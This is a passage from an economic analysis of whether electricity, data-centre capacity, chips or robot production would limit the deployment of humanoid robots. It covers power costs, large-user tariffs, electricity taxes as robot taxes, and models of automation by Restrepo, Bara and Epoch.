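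The comparison with wages depends even less on electricity. A robot that works half as fast as a person takes two hours to do an hour of human work, at a cost of about US$7.55, including 11 cents for electricity. That is much cheaper than a worker paid US$20 an hour, but more expensive than one paid US$3 even if the electricity is free. The electricity price affects the decision only where the robot and the worker cost almost the same.

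Larger robots and heavier models use more electricity, but the cost stays low.

| Robot and model | Electricity per hour | At US$0.14 per kWh | At US$0.28 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid, well-shared VLA | 0.24 kWh | 3 cents | 7 cents |
| Small humanoid, 200-watt server share | 0.40 kWh | 6 cents | 11 cents |
| Full-size humanoid, one-pass world action model | 0.75 kWh | 11 cents | 21 cents |
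| Full-size humanoid, four-pass world action model | 1.16 kWh | 16 cents | 33 cents |

Even the sharp rise in PJM's capacity price adds little to a robot's hourly cost. A robot that works only the day shift needs capacity in the busiest hours, so its operator may have to spread a full day's capacity charge over eight hours of work. At US$325 per MW per day, capacity for the robot's 400 watts costs 13 cents a day, or 1.6 cents per hour worked. At the 2024/25 price, it costs 0.14 cents per hour worked.

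Operators of robot servers can therefore afford electricity that would be too expensive for most other users. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that off-grid solar power in West Texas would cost 27 cents per kWh. At that price, electricity for the server would cost about 5 cents per robot-hour, only about 3 cents more than at the US$0.14 price.

### Who would feel higher prices

If robot users barely respond to price, other users have to cut back when electricity is short. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14,000 kWh, so one extra cent per kWh adds about US$140 to the cost of a tonne, compared with 0.4 cents to the cost of an hour of robot work. A smelter may therefore have to cut production at an electricity price that makes no difference to a robot owner. Higher electricity prices could also make robots more expensive, because their makers need aluminium, steel and other energy-intensive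 materials.

Households can't easily cut back. The average US home uses about 10,800 kWh a year, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. PJM's capacity price has risen by US$108 a year per kilowatt since 2024/25. If utilities passed on the full increase, a home with steady use would pay about US$130 more a year, and a home that used twice its average at peak times would pay about US$270 more. Long-term contracts protect some customers from part of the increase.

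Higher electricity prices could slow automation by turning the public against data centres. Governors in the PJM region have formed a group to represent their states' interests to the grid operator, and New York imposed a moratorium on very large data centres because of concern about bills. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warns that public opposition could make data-centre projects riskier for lenders, according to Utility Dive. Higher borrowing costs would affect the cost of robot servers more than electricity prices would, since most of a server's cost is the hardware.

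#### Tariffs for large users

Regulators are trying to protect other customers by making large users pay more of the costs they cause. Spencer and colleagues cite a count of 24 US states where regulators or utilities have approved or proposed special terms for data centres. A developer may have to put down a deposit in case it never builds, pay for a minimum amount of electricity for up to 20 years, or pay a fee if it closes early.

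Virginia's new rate class, which takes effect in January 2027, covers users above 25 MW with a load factor above 75%. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what other large customers pay.

These thresholds favour edge servers. At 200 watts per robot, 25 MW would serve 125,000 robots and 5 MW would serve 25,000, far more than one factory is likely to have. Even at a large data centre, servers for day-shift robots might avoid Virginia's tariff because their load factor would be too low. That would be odd, since a low load factor makes a customer more expensive to serve.

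The terms protect utilities better than households. They ensure a utility gets paid if a data centre closes, but a data centre that pays for its own connection may still not pay for the upgrades it causes elsewhere on the grid. Few states require data centres to cover their full cost. Georgia's legislature considered banning utilities from passing data-centre costs to other customers, then dropped the ban for more flexible rules. Data centres that generate their own electricity can also raise bills, because they buy less from the grid and leave other customers to pay more of its fixed cost.

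Technology companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft made a voluntary pledge at the White House in March to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Other customers would then not pay for capacity that data centres turn out not to need.

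PJM has chosen to keep its main auction and add the one-time purchase. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved only part of that plan in September because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). The Department of Energy urged PJM to charge large new users for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). PJM (2026) has since filed a revised plan to start the purchase in March 2027 and charge the large users that cause the shortfall.

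If such rules spread, operators of cloud servers for robots will pay more of the cost of new power plants. They could easily afford it, so these rules would slow automation less than a moratorium would.

### Taxing automation through its electricity

Governments could also raise the price of electricity to slow automation. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, ask whether an electricity tax could replace a tax on robots. Some economists have proposed robot taxes to protect jobs and reduce inequality, but a government would have to define what counts as a robot and then find the robots. That is especially hard for AI software, whereas electricity use is already metered.

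#### The model

The model has three inputs to production. Ordinary machines and buildings are K, automation (robots, 3D printers and AI) is Z, and human workers are L. Output is:

Y = A × K^α × (φZ + L)^(1−α)

A is the general level of productivity, and α measures how much ordinary capital contributes to output. In the term φZ + L, automation (Z) is a perfect substitute for workers (L). If φ is 2, one unit of automation does the work of two people. Ordinary capital, such as a factory building, makes both automation and workers more productive.

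Each unit of ordinary capital needs a fixed amount of electricity, ξK, and each unit of automation needs ξZ. A firm pays for its electricity, including any tax on it, and may also pay a robot tax at rate τZ. Investors put their savings into whichever kind of capital earns more, until both earn the same return.

A higher electricity price lowers the return on both kinds of capital, but more on the kind that uses more electricity. Investors shift away from automation if:

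ξZ ÷ ξK > 1 + τZ

When there is no robot tax, an electricity tax has a similar effect only if automation uses more electricity per dollar of capital than ordinary machines do. If automation uses less, the electricity tax makes investors favour robots over other machines.

#### Whether robots use more electricity than other machines

Gasteiger and colleagues estimate that industrial robots use more energy per dollar of capital than US manufacturing does overall. They divide the energy US manufacturers used in 2018 by the value of their capital and get 1.54 kWh per dollar. For an industrial robot, they assume 21,915 kWh a year over 14 years and a price of US$150,000, which gives 2.05 kWh per dollar.

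These two figures are not comparable because the manufacturers' figure covers one year of energy use and the robot's covers 14. On a yearly basis, the robot uses 0.15 kWh per dollar, about a tenth of the manufacturers' figure. The manufacturers' figure also includes fuel burned in furnaces and boilers, which an electricity tax would not affect. Robots would use more electricity per dollar than other capital only if electricity made up less than about 9.5% of manufacturers' energy use, and its share is probably higher. On these figures, an electricity tax could encourage firms to buy robots.

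The small humanoid in the example and its server use even less, about 1,170 kWh a year, or 0.04 kWh per dollar of the robot's US$30,000 price.

#### How large the tax would have to be

Even if the condition held, an electricity tax would be a weak substitute for a tax on humanoids. A 10% tax on the robot's hourly cost of US$3.42 would raise 34 cents an hour. Raising the same amount by taxing its electricity would take a rate of about 600%, which households and every other industry would also have to pay.

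An industrial robot is easier to tax through its electricity use. At US$0.14 per kWh, the robot in the paper uses about US$43,000 of electricity in its lifetime, more than a quarter of its purchase price. A 35% tax on that electricity would cost as much as a 10% tax on the robot's price.

Off-board compute would weaken the tax further. A robot has to charge where it works, but its server can be in another state or country with a lower tax. In the example, the tax would then no longer apply to half of the electricity. Gasteiger and colleagues don't consider this, and their model has only one kind of electricity at one price.

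The model also takes the electricity price as given, as if a country could import any amount without affecting it. A large robot fleet would raise the price, as data centres have in the PJM region, and higher prices would encourage investors to build power plants. The model has no technical progress, so robots never become cheaper or more efficient. It leaves out what the government does with the revenue, although spending it on retraining or lower taxes on wages might help workers more than a small change in the number of robots.

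## Would electricity or something else limit the pace of automation?

Humanoids still need too much human help, and factories make only tens of thousands of them a year, so electricity does not limit automation at today's fleet sizes. Electricity becomes a serious limit at about 100 million humanoids, if their models run in data centres. At a billion, data-centre capacity would probably hold automation back unless each robot needed far less server power than the 200 watts assumed earlier.

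### How a binding constraint works

Suppose a warehouse company runs its humanoids' models on its own servers. Each working robot needs 0.2 kilowatts of server capacity and 0.4 kilowatts of electricity, half of it for the robot's body. Then:

working robots = the smallest of (robots owned, server capacity ÷ 0.2 kW, electricity ÷ 0.4 kW)

The company owns 1,000 robots, has 120 kilowatts of servers and can draw 320 kilowatts from the grid. The servers can support 600 robots and the grid connection can support 800, so only 600 can work. Buying more robots or a larger connection would not raise that number. If the company adds 80 kilowatts of servers, 800 robots can work and electricity becomes the limit.

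A real company would have more room to adjust. It could switch to a lighter AI model, put chips in the robots or add a night shift. The easier such substitutions are, the less a shortage of any one input limits output.

### Restrepo's model of shared computation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, in which computers can do any job given enough computation. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is:

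X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω)

Here ω stands for a kind of work, L(ω) is the human labour spent on it and Q(ω) the computation. The cost α(ω) is the computation needed to replace one unit of human labour. All kinds of work draw on one limited stock:

sum of Q(ω) over all work ≤ Q

Even when a computer can do a job, using it may be too expensive because the same computation would be worth more elsewhere. So among the jobs open to people with a given skill, firms first automate the one that needs the least computation.

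Suppose an office worker earns US$20 an hour and can file invoices, write letters or negotiate contracts. Replacing an hour of this work takes 1 unit of computation for invoices, 5 for letters and 20 for contracts. Firms start to automate invoices when the price of a unit falls to US$20. The wage then falls along with the price of computation, and workers move to letters and contracts. Once nobody files invoices by hand, the wage can rise again, because the growing economy needs more of the work that only people do. Firms automate negotiation last, and from then on an hour of the worker's time earns what 20 units of computation cost.

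In this model, wages no longer keep pace with economic growth. Output grows as fast as computation does, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo still finds that workers as a group earn more than before, since they could withdraw from the automated economy and produce as they used to.

#### Where electricity enters

That reassuring result holds only if computation and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo points out that people who withdrew would have to compete with the AI economy for anything else in limited supply, such as land or energy. He expects little damage, partly because AI would help to expand the energy supply. He shows that even without that help, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though wages alone might not.

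His treatment of physical work also includes electricity, by making Q a bundle of computation and energy. This keeps the model simple but makes it impossible to tell which of the two is scarce. A separate limit on electricity would change the order in which firms automate jobs, because they would also weigh how much electricity each job takes. On the estimates above, an office agent uses about 2.5 kWh to do an hour of human work. A small humanoid and its server use 0.4 kWh, or 0.8 kWh if the robot works at half a person's speed. If electricity were the only scarce input, firms would automate the physical work first.

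Restrepo also takes the growth of computation as given. He cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 operations a second in the long run, compared with about 10^21 today, but his model does not link that growth to electricity generation.

The model distinguishes a shortage of computation from a shortage of know-how. When computation is short, automation spreads gradually and wages move smoothly. When know-how is short, computers take over a job as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages can jump. In that case, workers in the last jobs that machines cannot do earn a premium, then lose it all at once when those jobs are automated. A power shortage would act like a shortage of computation, but a breakthrough in robot skill could bring sudden change.

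### Physical work in Restrepo's model

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) separates physical from cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, but easily do some things people find hard, such as algebra. Bara therefore assumes that physical work takes much more computation than cognitive work, and that some essential tasks would take an infinite amount.

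If computers do the cognitive work, people do the physical work, and output equals (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β, workers keep a share β of all income however much computation there is. Output still grows with computation, but more slowly. If β is 0.5 and computation grows by 20% a year with a fixed workforce, output grows by about 10% a year.

In Bara's numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates depend on a unit error. His introduction puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year, about 30 million times less. With the correct figure, there would already be enough computation for cognitive work, and enough for physical work in about six years. The example also assumes only 500,000 workers. For the roughly 7 trillion hours that people work worldwide, the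 corrected calculation gives about 50 years.

Bara also seems to overstate the gap between physical and cognitive work when he assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that one token takes around 10^12 operations. At the 1.5 million tokens an hour assumed above, office work would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations an hour, 15,000 times Bara's figure for cognitive work. A robot running DreamZero has about two Thors' worth of computing, or some 7 × 10^18 operations an hour, which is only about five times as much. Tokens that the server has cached need less computation, which lowers the figure for office work, so the real gap may be tenfold or a hundredfold, still far below ten million.

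Physical work is harder to automate today mainly because robots lack skill and reliability. More chips and power would help only indirectly, by making it possible to train better models.

### What GATE leaves out

In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, spending on chips and research produces more computation, which automates more tasks. That raises output, and investors put part of the extra output back into AI. But the faster the stock of computation grows, the more each new unit costs.

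The Epoch team says that this rising cost does not fully capture the need for electricity or chip factories, and that adding such limits could substantially affect the timing and degree of AI deployment. A rich enough investor can always pay a rising cost to go faster, but paying more only partly shortens the wait for power, by funding on-site turbines or solar panels.

*GATE* also treats all labour as a single range of tasks that differ only in complexity, with no separate category for manual work. The team's explanation is that there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of how robots produce output. The model therefore can't show whether robots or electricity would run short first.

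### How many robots factories make

Annual installations of industrial robots are growing again after levelling off at about 550,000 in 2024. (A summary by Spencer and colleagues misprints that figure as 55,000.) Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. If that growth continued and no robots wore out, about 14 million would be in operation by 2035, not far below Wood Mackenzie's 16 million.

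Robot installations grew by 20% in China and 12% in the United States in 2025, and fell in Japan, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. IFR points to investment by carmakers, labour shortages and companies moving production between countries to explain such differences, and does not mention electricity.

Humanoid output is much smaller but growing much faster. Makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Ngo (2026), *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary:

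- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, as reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.
- Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000.
- A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. It may include machines that the others leave out.

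Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Forecasts for the whole year are between 50,000 and 60,000. Earlier forecasts were too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 sales in China, by far the largest market.

IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 500,000 for the same year. Fortune reports that Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

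Humanoid robot prices vary more than sixfold. Unitree launched its small G1 at US$16,000. Spencer and colleagues put humanoids for industrial use at US$100,000 or more, though some makers aim for US$20,000 to US$30,000. Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of US$1.6 billion on about 60,000 robots this year, or roughly US$27,000 each, so most buyers are choosing the cheaper machines.

### What robots can do without help

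Most humanoids do not yet replace workers. IDC found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while factories and warehouses were running early pilots. But TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. The two figures may partly cover the same robots, since a humanoid that greets customers in a shop is in commercial use. According to DIGITIMES, shops, theme parks and public venues supplied most of the growth in the third quarter.

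Some robots, such as X Square Robot's parcel handlers, already do repetitive work. Spencer and colleagues also describe robotic dogs that inspect cement plants. But they judge that multi-purpose robots cannot yet compete with human labour in many regions, except in very standardised processes.

Reliability largely determines whether a robot saves labour. Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure.

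| Success rate | Failures per hour | Human time per robot-hour | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 24 minutes | 2.5 |
| 95% | 3 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 7 seconds | 500 |

At a wage of US$20 an hour, the helper costs US$8 per robot-hour if the robot succeeds 80% of the time and 40 cents if it succeeds 99%. Electricity for the robot and its server costs about 6 cents per robot-hour, so raising the success rate from 80% to 99% would save a buyer far more than free electricity would. The 80% figure is π0.5's success rate at boxing a roll of tape in tests by Pohland and colleagues. Robots on more standardised jobs do better.

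Part of the difficulty is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robots need recordings of physical work, which are scarce and expensive to make. Some of the humanoids in IDC's count are used to collect these recordings.

### Chips and memory

Each robot that computes on board needs its own chip. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million chips the size of a Thor would take about 10,000 silicon wafers, which is negligible next to data-centre GPU production. They expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030.

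Robot chips compete with data-centre chips for production lines. Samsung made Nvidia's previous robot chip, Orin, on an older process, but TSMC makes its successor, Thor, on the same process as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia earns a higher margin on the GPUs, so it has a reason to give them the scarce capacity.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that running a robot's model off-board saves advanced silicon only if each GPU serves more than about seven robots. One B300 could serve at most about seven with DreamZero, so offloading that model saves no advanced silicon. Offloading a VLA does better, since 24 robots can share one consumer GPU.

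Memory is currently scarcer than silicon. A Thor carries 128 gigabytes, four times as much as the Xavier chip two generations earlier. AI data centres use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to Spencer and colleagues. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, which takes about as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, or nearly seven Thors' worth. That is not far from the break-even of about five robots given earlier.

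Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage that caps new AI servers at about 25 GW a year could last until at least late 2027. Helium supply is another risk, because chipmakers use the gas for cooling and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants.

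### The case against electricity as the limit

Litowitz and colleagues conclude that hardware deployment was the binding constraint on AI in 2024. They estimate that AI produced about 125 tokens per person per day, although the electricity it used in the United States could have produced 44,500.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The 44,500 figure is based on the 65 TWh that AI data centres used in 2024, so none of that electricity was spare. At the paper's 0.0005 watt-hours per token, 125 tokens a day for everyone on Earth would take only 0.18 TWh a year. Either the rest went to training and other uses, or the token count is far too low. Google alone was processing about 33 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025, more than 30 times the paper's worldwide figure for 2024, though the two counts may define tokens differently.

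A better argument is that AI used only 1.6% of US electricity in 2024, so the country clearly generated enough for more AI. But a data centre can't use more power than its grid connection delivers, and elsewhere in the paper, Litowitz and colleagues describe every data centre as limited by power.

RethinkX argues that robots would help expand their own power supply faster by making and installing solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Solar power already met three-quarters of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. The argument is strongest once there are many capable robots, which is also when they would need the power. It is weaker for delays from permits, grid studies and local opposition, which make up much of the wait for new power and which robots can't shorten.

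Power is also the cheapest thing a robot needs. Spencer and colleagues estimate that a leading AI data centre, including its chips, costs US$40,000 to US$50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant. The table applies these figures to one small humanoid.

| Input for one humanoid | Approximate cost | How quickly supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | US$27,000 | Shipments almost quadrupled in a year |
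| 200 W of data centre, with chips | US$8,000–10,000 | About 2 years for a new memory factory |
| 400 W of power plant, at nuclear prices | US$1,600–4,000 | Up to 5 to 10 years for a grid connection |

### The case for electricity as the limit

The last column of the table supports the opposing argument, that electricity could be the limit. A shortage of robots or memory attracts new factories within a few years, while a shortage of grid capacity can last a decade. If demand for robots grew suddenly, power supply would be the slowest of the three to catch up.

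Copper supply could take even longer to expand. Litowitz and colleagues report that data centres need 27 to 66 tonnes of copper per megawatt and that a major new mine takes 15 to 20 years to open. Servers for 100 million robots would draw 20 GW and need 0.5 to 1.3 million tonnes, which is manageable when the world uses 28 million tonnes a year. Servers for a billion robots would need 5 to 13 million tonnes, on top of demand from electric cars and new power lines.

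Robots and office agents share data centres, and operators will tend to give capacity to whoever pays most for it. Suppose an office agent uses 20 kWh to do a day's work worth US$240, or US$12 per kWh. A humanoid that works at half speed for eight hours replaces four hours of human labour, worth US$80 at US$20 an hour. Subtracting US$27 for the robot itself leaves US$53 to pay for 1.6 kWh in the data centre, or US$33 per kWh.

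Robot operators could therefore outbid users of office agents where wages are high. With a four-pass world action model, however, the server would use 5.8 kWh, and the operator could pay only about US$9 per kWh. Where workers earn US$3 an hour, the robot could not cover its own cost. Competition for data centres would mostly hold back robots in low-wage countries and robots whose models need a lot of compute.

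### Which limit binds at each fleet size

The next table estimates how long each input would take to support one million, 100 million and one billion humanoids. It makes these assumptions:

- Each robot needs 200 watts for itself and 200 watts in a data centre. All the robots work the same eight hours a day.
- Humanoid output grows from 55,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, which is 74% a year. It continues at that rate until it reaches 90 million a year, about as many vehicles as the world's car industry makes.
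- Robots get a tenth of new AI servers, at the 2030 rate of 24 GW a year including cooling.
- They also get a tenth of the growth in data-centre capacity in the IEA's base case, which averages 16 GW a year to 2035, and a tenth of the yearly growth in world electricity use.
- Robots and servers do not wear out, and power per robot does not fall.

| Time needed for | 1 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
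|---|---|---|---|
| Making the robots | 4 years | 12 years | 22 years |
| AI servers | 1 month | 8 years | 83 years |
| Data-centre capacity | 6 weeks | 12 years | 120 years |
| Electricity generated over a year | 4 days | 1 year | 11 years |

#### One million

A million humanoids need too little power for electricity to limit their deployment, except at sites with weak grid connections. Manufacturing capacity may not be the limit either. IDC expected several makers to be able to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026, and their combined capacity would roughly match or exceed this year's sales. At this scale, the pace depends mainly on how many buyers find a robot useful, which depends on what robots can do.

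#### 100 million

Building 100 million robots would take about 12 years, and so would building the data-centre capacity to run them. Small changes in the assumptions determine which finishes last. With a well-shared VLA at 39 watts per robot, the data centres would be ready in two to three years, so robot production would limit the pace. With a one-pass world action model at 310 watts per robot, the data centres would take 19 years and become the limit.

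The weakest assumption is that robots get a tenth of new data-centre capacity. If they could outbid other users and take half, adding enough capacity for them would take only two and a half years at 200 watts per robot. Office automation would then slow down instead.

Within data centres, memory will probably be a tighter limit than power until late 2027. After that, power will probably be the tighter limit, as new chip factories open while the queues for grid connections remain.

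#### One billion

If each robot needed 200 watts of server power, building the data centres for a billion humanoids would take longer than making the robots. The two would take about equally long at 36 watts per robot, which is close to what a vision-language-action (VLA) model needs today when its server is well shared among robots. If chips kept improving at 35% a year and models stopped growing, server power per robot would fall from 200 to 36 watts in about six years. Supplying the electricity would take 11 years, which is less than the time needed to make the robots.

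Wear and tear would make robot production a tighter limit than the table suggests. The largest fleet that factories can sustain equals yearly output times the number of years a robot lasts. An industry making 90 million robots a year could keep 900 million in service if they lasted ten years, but only 270 million if they lasted three. With three-year lifetimes, sustaining a billion robots would require making more than 330 million a year, and the fleet might never grow large enough to strain the grid.

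If data centres were in short supply, robot makers could also put the chips back in the robots. Chips for 100 million robots would take about a million wafers. On the growth path in the table, makers would be building about 40 million robots a year by 2038, the scale at which Chiam and colleagues expect chip supply to tighten.
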